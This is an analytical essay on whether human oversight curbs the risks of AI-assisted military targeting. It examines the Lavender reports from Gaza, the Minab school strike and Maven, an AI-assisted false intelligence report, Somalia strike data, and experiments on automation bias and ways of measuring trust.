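In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account of an AI system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to Keating's summary of the account in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system that made errors as much as 10% of the time.

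According to +972, the 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, so it is the share of them marked by mistake. If that share held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these errors, since most of the people mistaken for militants were probably men.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that a system combined data about individuals for analysts to use, but they disagree about whether analysts then made a real decision. Both accounts could be partly true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did.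 Nobody outside the military can check the officers' figures of 20 seconds per review and a 10% error rate.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, haste may not have been the main cause of civilian deaths. Someone had to choose the score above which a person counted as a militant, and the officers said that the number of names changed with that choice. Suppose that 5% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores are on the list by mistake. If commanders lower that score to add another 10,000 people, and 20% of those are mistakes, the error rate for the whole list is 10%. A reviewer who knows only that average will assume it applies to the added names, whose error rate is twice as high.

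Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill, and the officers said the limit was at times 15 or 20 for a junior militant. Suppose 100 strikes each target one marked man and kill an average of one bystander, and 10 of the marked men are not militants. The strikes then kill 100 bystanders and 10 wrongly marked men. Perfect checking of the names would prevent 10 strikes and save 20 of these 110 people, but the other 90 would still die. The officers' account is therefore at least as much about what commanders permitted as about how far operators trusted a machine. More careful checking could still have saved lives, but the officers also described pressure to produce more targets, which would have left operators little time for it.

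### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

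Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the lowest, 156 people, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, while a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Some accounts give 168 as the total and another gives it as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two.

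The school was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images in which a wall separating the school from the compound appeared at some point from 2013 to 2016. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that later images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The US target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

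The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but with a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late.

Most of what the public knows about what happened next comes from unnamed sources. Some told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

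Other sources, whom Bloomberg described as involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which relays their account, adds that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site.

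Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts instead. They believed the analysts had missed subtle changes in the images and public information about the school that software might have caught. Palantir has also said there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

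These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People may have put the site on a list years ago, and Maven may then have recommended it because it was still listed as a military facility. In that case, the software would have worked as designed, but its recommendation would still have been wrong. Staff who took the recommendation as fresh evidence would have been counting the old record twice. Officers working from paper lists could have made the same mistake, but they probably could not have handled more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

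Albergotti published in March, before details of the internal review leaked, so Bloomberg's sources may have known more about how staff used Maven. But all of these sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to shift blame towards or away from the software.

Claude's part in the strike is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

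The Pentagon's own findings could settle much of this, but according to O'Connor, they were still unpublished on 26 November. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April, which Central Command then kept. Cohen's sources said that by early July, leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

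### What changed after Minab

The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets and follow stricter procedures for updating information on old targets before a strike.

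Public information makes this check much stronger because it is independent of the military's own records. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The new flags may also be more useful than the warnings about old data that commanders reportedly bypassed. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. If most records are old, a warning about age appears on most targets and does little to help a commander find the one that has become a school. A flag that points to a playground is harder to dismiss, but it works only if someone has time to read it and commanders cannot bypass it too.

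Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. A flagged site could therefore keep its military label until a person changes it, and staff using another system might never see the flag. Analysts could also rely too much on the upgrade's new checks by treating the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military. No published test shows how many outdated targets the checks catch or miss.

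### The Chinese ship

During the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that this belief came from an "entirely false" intelligence report, by an analyst who had used AI, that misidentified the cargo. One source thought the incident had "almost started a war". According to Keating's summary of the CNN story, military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error.

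Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias, but too little is public to show that. CNN did not explain how the analyst used AI or how the mistake was found. The analyst may have accepted a false answer from the AI without checking it, or misread a correct one.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from. If that happened here, the report no longer showed that uncertainty when it reached the people planning to board the ship. They may have thought they were relying on a colleague, and a warning about trusting AI would not have helped them if they did not know AI was involved.

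Wrongly boarding a Chinese ship could have started a war between nuclear powers, so the decision to board required extremely strong evidence. A single report, even one made with high confidence, should not have been enough without independent evidence about the cargo.

### Somalia

Shabibi also tried to measure whether civilian harm changed when US forces began using Maven. His analysis, which The Intercept published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there with those in the two years after. Maven arrived in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

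The data comes from Airwars, which records every known US strike in Somalia since 2007. Its researchers use military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal documents obtained by journalists (The Intercept, 2020). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the table, except deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

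| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Minimum civilian deaths** | 25 | 79 |
| **Minimum deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| **Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

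Changes to the rules for strikes in Somalia could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike without any AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The War Horse reports that the Obama administration had already widened the authority to strike in 2016, so the period before Maven also mixes different rules.

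However, the faster pace may be partly an effect of Maven, whose goals include finding more targets and speeding up strikes. An analysis that adjusted for the number of strikes would remove that effect along with the effect of the new rules. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi himself wrote that drawing significant conclusions from a large enough sample is "nigh impossible".

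The death counts are uncertain too. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007. That range counts only incidents that Airwars rated as fairly well reported or that the US military had confirmed. Shabibi's figures probably include less certain reports, or incidents that Airwars has since reassessed. The US military had confirmed only five civilian deaths. Better official data is unlikely, because US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. It has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

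Shabibi has better support for his conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The figures do not rule out a reduction, since looser rules might have led to even more deaths without Maven. They also don't show what operators did with its detections. Manson's book reports that early versions detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those accuracy rates may not apply to Somalia, where Maven's developers had collected much of their training footage. If Maven performed that badly there, operators would have been right to ignore it, but nobody has published evidence of whether they did.

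### Four causes that "over-reliance" can hide

A person who approves a wrong target may trust the software too much, but may also have a false record, too little time, or orders that rule out a proper check. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what a careful reviewer would have needed in order to reject the target.

| Cause | What the reviewer would have needed | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
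| **Bad data** | A correct record | Connect and update the databases |
| **Too little time** | Longer to study evidence already at hand | More reviewers, or fewer targets |
| **Command policy** | Orders that permit or require a proper check | Different rules, thresholds and staffing |
| **Individual deference** | Willingness to disagree with the software | Training, and displays that show reasons for doubt |

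Bad data is the best-documented cause of the Minab strike. But recent images, an analyst's note and public listings contained better evidence, so a full explanation must also cover why nobody looked beyond the false record. Lawfare argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment to do so.

Lack of time is an obvious possible explanation. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for reviewing a target. Reviewers were short of time because commanders had chosen to hit so many targets on the first day. An air-defence crew has little time because the missile is already on its way, but the Minab compound was a fixed site that planners had years to check.

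So the time staff have to check targets depends partly on command policy, as it may have in Gaza. Who is available to check them also depends on policy. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90% the teams that help commanders avoid civilian harm. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career and that he could hardly find people for it as early as 2017. Telling the remaining staff to be more sceptical of Maven would not fix the staff shortage.

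Policy also determines whether anyone learns from a mistake. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it copies how the military already works. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

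Individual deference to the software has the least direct evidence. To show it, investigators would need to find a reviewer who had the time, a visible reason for doubt and the authority to refuse, but approved the target because the software had recommended it. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff were overconfident in Maven, but no published account describes such a reviewer. Experiments, including some with Israeli personnel, can test for deference more directly. The Pentagon's unpublished report on Minab may contain the evidence, because investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike.

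## Do experiments show too much trust or too little?

Experiments on military decisions have found both too much trust and too little. In a simulated drone strike, people usually reversed their own judgement when a robot disagreed, although its answers were random. But US Army cadets seldom switched to an AI's wrong answer, and AI labels made no detectable difference to Australian trainee officers. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from a person. These results conflict less than they seem to, because people tended to follow the machine when they had little evidence of their own and to disregard it when they could examine the evidence themselves. Some of the studies also cannot show whether trust was too high or too low, because they did not compare people's decisions with a right answer.

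### Following a robot that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 students fly 12 simulated drone missions. On every mission, the student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemy fighters and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A humanoid robot gave its own view, and the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had told them that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

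The robot told students that it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, it processed nothing and simply agreed with the student on half of the missions and disagreed on the other half, regardless of the right answer. When it disagreed, students changed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time. They almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed, so their accuracy over all 12 missions fell less, to roughly 63%.

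A second experiment, run online with 423 American adults, gave a stronger result. Participants changed 67.3% of their identifications when a virtual robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

People who kept an answer that the robot had endorsed also became about 16 points more confident on a scale from 0 to 100, even though the endorsement was no evidence that the answer was right. In a real headquarters, a commander might take that extra confidence as a sign that the analyst had found more evidence.

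The robot's appearance mattered little. In the first experiment, Holbrook and colleagues found no detectable difference in how often people reversed their answers when a life-sized robot was in the room and when it was projected. In the second, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine and 65.1% with a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box. The humanoid and the talking machine commented on people's choices and sometimes thanked them for changing their minds. Since people changed their answers nearly as often with the text box, politeness and social pressure explain little of the result.

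People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give way to it. The researchers take this as evidence that these participants trusted its competence. That is plausible, but participants rated the robot after the missions, so having followed it several times may have given them a reason to rate it highly.

### Was it unreasonable to follow the robot?

A robot that guesses deserves no trust, so by the usual definition these people over-trusted it. But they did not know it was guessing. Suppose a person is right with probability p and believes that the robot is right with probability q, with unrelated errors. If they disagree about a choice between two options, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the robot is

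q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

When the person and the robot disagree, the chance that the robot is right is above 50% whenever its accuracy (q) is higher than the person's (p), so the person should side with whichever is usually more accurate. Someone who is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is right 90% of the time should put that chance at 78% and switch to the robot's answer. The robot was actually right 50% of the time, which makes the chance 28%.

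Participants believed that the robot was better at the task than they were. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They also switched mainly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, students who switched had rated their confidence at 49 on average, against 66 for those who did not. Switching was sensible given their belief that the robot was better, but that belief was mistaken.

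The robot disagreed with participants on six of 12 missions. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people could have worked out from this that it was faulty, but that would have been hard. Someone who expects to be right on only 55% of missions should expect a robot that is right on 90% to disagree with them on 46%, or between five and six out of 12. Nobody told participants the right answers, so they had no other way to find out.

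Still, they had very little reason to rate the robot so highly. It had told them what it was built for, and students in the laboratory had also seen it agree with them on one practice mission. A crew that receives an unfamiliar system during an operation may have no more evidence than that.

The experiment could not have detected too little trust, because the robot's advice was worthless. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, students who always followed it would have raised their accuracy from 72% to 90%, and those who kept their own answers would have trusted it too little. The task also tested memory for symbols, not the ability to recognise a target, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that it was not very stressful and did not resemble real military procedures.

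### Does knowing more about AI help?

People who know a little about AI may rely on it more than those who know nothing or those who know a lot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

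In most rounds, a "team member" then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The team member was either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described it either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether its advice was right, regardless of the description.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% further up and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

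The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes. Some of the extra changes in the middle may have corrected a wrong answer. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain because few people were there. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The 16% comes from a statistical model that allows the curve only one bend, although the unadjusted averages also rise and then fall.

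Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice from a system described as extensively tested. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Participants may have been relying on the AI more when they were worse at the task themselves, as they should.

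### Do cadets rely on AI better than civilians?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The main results cover the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer against a guide.

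| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Rounds counted** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Switched to wrong advice** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Did not switch to right advice** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| **Predicted chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong** | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is about twice the second because the two have different denominators. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. That is close to 516, which suggests that the 3.9% is a share of all such rounds. But the AI was right in about half of them, so nobody could have followed wrong advice there. If we count only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the cadets' figure becomes 7.8% (20 of about 258) and the public's becomes 18.0%.

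The figures of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public come from a regression on the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. The regression adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, beliefs about AI, age and sex, which changed the figures only slightly. Cadets who received wrong advice therefore switched to it about one time in 12, not one in 25. The gap between cadets and the public is still large, and the 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) do not overlap.

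Kahn and colleagues count every failure to switch to correct advice as "algorithm aversion" and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The count is too broad to support this. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them, or 89%. In many of those rounds, the cadet must already have had the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

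A rough calculation can exclude the rounds in which the AI confirmed a right answer. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right. If their first answers in the easier rounds were right equally often, the AI confirmed a right answer about 199 times and tried to correct a mistake about 59 times. In that case, cadets refused about 30 of the corrections, or half. If only 60% of their first answers were right, they refused about 72% of corrections. Cadets may therefore have turned down a lot of good advice, but the 44.4% figure does not measure how much. The nearly identical figures for cadets and the public also do not show that both groups rejected good advice equally often.

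Even when people do reject an algorithm's advice, they may not be averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer. If someone would have ignored a human analyst too, their refusal does not show an aversion to algorithms in particular. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI.

### Did training make the difference?

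Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the matched public sample. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. Differences between the samples could also have contributed, since the cadets were students at an American military academy who volunteered in 2025, whereas the public sample came from nine countries in 2022.

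A general questionnaire about trust would have missed the difference in behaviour, because average trust in AI was similar among cadets (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the public (0.59). The two groups did differ on one question, whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement exceeded agreement by 7 points. An operator can be enthusiastic about AI and still doubt that it is better at a particular job.

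Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Matched members of the public showed almost no such difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust among the cadets, but the advice was right half the time under either description. The cadets sensibly matched their reliance to the description, but not to how well the adviser performed. An army that honestly reports its test results would benefit from officers who respond this way. The experiment does not show whether the same officers would notice a well-tested system failing in the field.

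### Approving a strike on a machine's word

Identifying an aircraft in a survey has no consequences, even imaginary ones. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied a graver decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026).

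*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed, without testing it, that people will rubber-stamp an AI's targets, though he also warns against relying on a single study.

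This is good evidence that Israeli personnel do not automatically prefer intelligence from a machine to intelligence from a person. We can't conclude that they trusted the machine too little, because a difference in approval rates does not show that the AI's intelligence was at least as good.

The threshold for acting on a warning could also explain the effect of collateral damage. Suppose an officer believes that human intelligence is right 90% of the time and AI intelligence 80%. If a strike is justified when the information is at least 70% likely to be right, the officer should approve a strike based on either source. If more bystanders are at risk and the threshold rises to 85%, the officer should approve only the strike based on human intelligence, even though the officer's view of AI hasn't changed.

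Comparing people's trust in an AI with their trust in human officers can also hide too much trust in both. Suppose personnel approve 70% of targets from officers and 60% of targets from an AI, but only half of the targets in each group are lawful. They trust the AI less than the officers, but they approve too many targets from both.

Holbrook and colleagues found a related reluctance to attack among people who followed the robot too readily. Participants who had first identified a target as an ally were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified an enemy. The researchers suggest that people may be more easily misled by bad advice to hold fire than by bad advice to attack. Wrongly holding fire could be the more dangerous mistake for an air-defence crew facing a real missile.

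The Israeli result is compatible with the accounts of anonymous officers who described 20-second reviews in Gaza, because a person who hesitates over one strike in an experiment may still hurry through a long list when a commander wants it finished. But the result is evidence against the idea that people naturally approve strikes hastily whenever a machine recommends a target.

### What officers say they would trust

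Senior officers also say that their trust depends on how AI is used. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Such a survey shows people descriptions of a product or policy whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's opinions. Here the descriptions varied in how a military would use the AI, what would result and who would oversee it.

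Officers reported more trust in AI that served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and remained under some human control. International oversight also increased their trust. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members were generally doubtful about teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a comparably powerful enemy.

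Lushenko argues that his survey findings contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The findings do show that officers place conditions on trusting AI. But the claim is about behaviour, and the survey measured only stated trust, which is weak evidence of what people will do under pressure, as Daly's overloaded officers showed.

### When labels make no difference

Israeli personnel and American officers had time to think about an AI's role, but Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a faster decision in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. In 2024, they put 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun that protected a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying either a gun or something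 harmless, such as a camera or phone. The trainee could shoot by clicking the mouse, but the rules allowed this only after the trainee had positively identified hostile intent.

Some clips carried labels, either correct or incorrect, like those that image-recognition software puts around objects. Neither kind made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees relied on their own eyes, perhaps because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

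Ignoring the labels protected the trainees from wrong ones, but correct labels could have helped them. In one series of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. For the sharper version of these clips, the published estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the object was a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera. They apparently shot most of the people holding cameras. Paying attention to correct labels could have prevented many of those shootings.

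The labels could still have helped in exactly those cases. The analysis estimated one effect across both objects, so averaging could have hidden a benefit for cameras. With only 81 trainees, the study could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It therefore gives some evidence of too little reliance, but not enough to estimate how much.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the three experiments that asked people to identify something and had a right answer. Its switching rates for the aircraft task are estimates for the easier rounds, based on the assumption that half of the advice was right. In that case, the AI disagreed with about half of people's first answers, however good those answers were.

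| | Simulated drone strike | Aircraft identification | Remote-controlled gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People's own evidence** | Memory of a symbol seen for 0.65 seconds | Partly hidden aircraft and a guide | Video of the person |
| **Answered before seeing the advice** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Information about the machine** | It might make mistakes | Extensively tested, or still in testing | Labels could be wrong |
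| **Time** | No limit on the answer | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | About 20 seconds a clip |
| **Influence of the machine** | People switched in 58% to 67% of disagreements | Public switched in about 28%, cadets in about 19% | No detectable effect |

The quality of people's own evidence fits the pattern best. Participants in the drone experiment could not look at the symbol again, so when the robot disagreed, they had only an uncertain memory to go on. Participants identifying aircraft could compare visible features with a guide, and the trainees at the gun could watch what the stranger did. The three experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this was the cause, but results within them also suggest it. Holbrook and colleagues found that less confident people deferred more often. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their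 answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, and less likely to do so if they had done well in practice.

Warnings about the machine's mistakes do not explain why people followed the robot but ignored the labels, since the robot and the Australian researchers gave much the same warning. Knowing that a machine is sometimes wrong does not help people much when they have no other evidence.

Answering first does not explain the difference between the drone and aircraft results either, since participants did so in both tasks. It also did not stop unsure participants from abandoning the right answer.

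None of these people had a chance to learn how good the machine's advice was. Drone participants received no feedback, and aircraft participants received it only in practice, before the advice began. They could therefore keep trusting a machine that was wrong half the time. With feedback, they might have stopped following it within a few rounds. But feedback does not guarantee good reliance. The students in the rectangle experiment received it and still kept overruling a machine that was better than they were.

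The military participants appear less deferential than the civilians, but most of them had a different task. Only the West Point study gave military and civilian participants the same task, and its cadets performed it better than the civilians. Taken together, the studies do not show that soldiers are immune to automation bias.

All the experiments were also too short to test for the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues observed in people monitoring a consistent machine. Participants in the drone, aircraft and gun experiments each made 10 or 12 decisions, and the advice they received was often wrong. A targeting analyst may see hundreds of correct recommendations before the first serious error. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice might rise after a month of mostly correct recommendations.

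A time limit of a few seconds reproduces only part of the pressure of combat. Someone identifying aircraft in a survey does not risk dying in the next minute because of a mistake, or getting into trouble for holding up an operation. These experiments cannot show whether fear would make operators seize on a machine's answer or trust only what they can see.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about disasters, because none involved a search for survivors. An analyst who glimpses a shape in moving drone footage may defer to the software as easily as someone trying to remember a symbol. One who can stop the video and enlarge the picture is in a position closer to that of participants in the aircraft task. But these experiments did not test what people do when the machine gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues point out that their participants always had to receive a suggestion before they could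 change an answer, so the study could not measure errors of omission. Cadets who rarely accept a wrong answer from an AI might still overlook a survivor when the AI gives no answer.

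## How can trust and reliance be measured?

Researchers measure trust by questioning operators, watching how they use the machine, and recording signals from their bodies. None of these measures alone shows whether an operator relies on the machine the right amount, because that also depends on when the machine is right. The US Army has surveyed and filmed soldiers as they used armed robots, and its published results show how hard it is to tell whether the soldiers' trust was justified.

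### Questionnaires

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports that researchers have proposed more than 60 measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. One of the most widely used is a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is reliable", and people rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, so researchers usually reverse those ratings before averaging all 12.

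Questionnaires are inexpensive, and researchers can use them to ask about trust itself, an attitude nobody can observe directly. But people usually fill them in after the task, when they may have forgotten their moments of doubt. A single score also averages over everything the machine did, so an operator who trusts a drone's camera but distrusts its navigation may get the same score as one who has mild doubts about both. And the score doesn't show what people will do. Daly's busy officers accepted most of the recommendations from software they distrusted.

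A high trust score alone does not show whether people trust a system too much or the right amount. If a search team rates its trust in a drone at 6 out of 7, that may be justified if the drone's reports are right 98% of the time, but far too high if they are right 60% of the time. Even a tester who knows the drone's accuracy cannot compare it directly with the score, because a rating of 6 out of 7 does not mean that the team expects six in seven reports to be right.

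Testers can ask the operator how likely each recommendation is to be right before revealing whether it was, then check whether those rated at 80% were right about 80% of the time. But an operator in a real emergency has no time for such questions, and answering them may make the operator think more carefully than usual.

### Behaviour

Testers measure reliance directly by logging each recommendation and whether the operator accepts it, overrides it or checks it first. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled the vehicle in each photograph as enemy or friendly. Students could open the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking, so leaving a photograph unopened meant relying on the software without checking it.

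In one experiment, students used four drones that labelled vehicles. For some students all four drones were perfectly accurate, while for others one was right only 70% of the time. Students who had the faulty drone but no information about accuracy gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often. Others with the faulty drone were told each drone's accuracy beforehand and, after each answer, whether they had been right. They rated the faulty drone lower than the rest, but identified targets only slightly more accurately than the uninformed students. The information would therefore have seemed more useful to a tester who looked only at trust ratings than to one who looked only at accuracy.

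The same behaviour can have several causes. An operator who accepts a machine's recommendation may have reached the same answer alone, so testers need to find out what the operator would have decided without it. A student might leave a photograph unopened out of trust, or because another drone needed attention.

Testers can also time how long an operator takes to step in, for example when they make a simulated vehicle drift off its route. A long delay may mean that the operator trusted the vehicle or was looking at another screen. An operator who steps in quickly may have good judgement or may just be in the habit of taking over at every wobble, so testers should also count how often the operator steps in when nothing is wrong. Shaw made a related measurement in a second experiment by counting how often people defending one area of a map intervened in another area defended by automation.

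### Bodily signals

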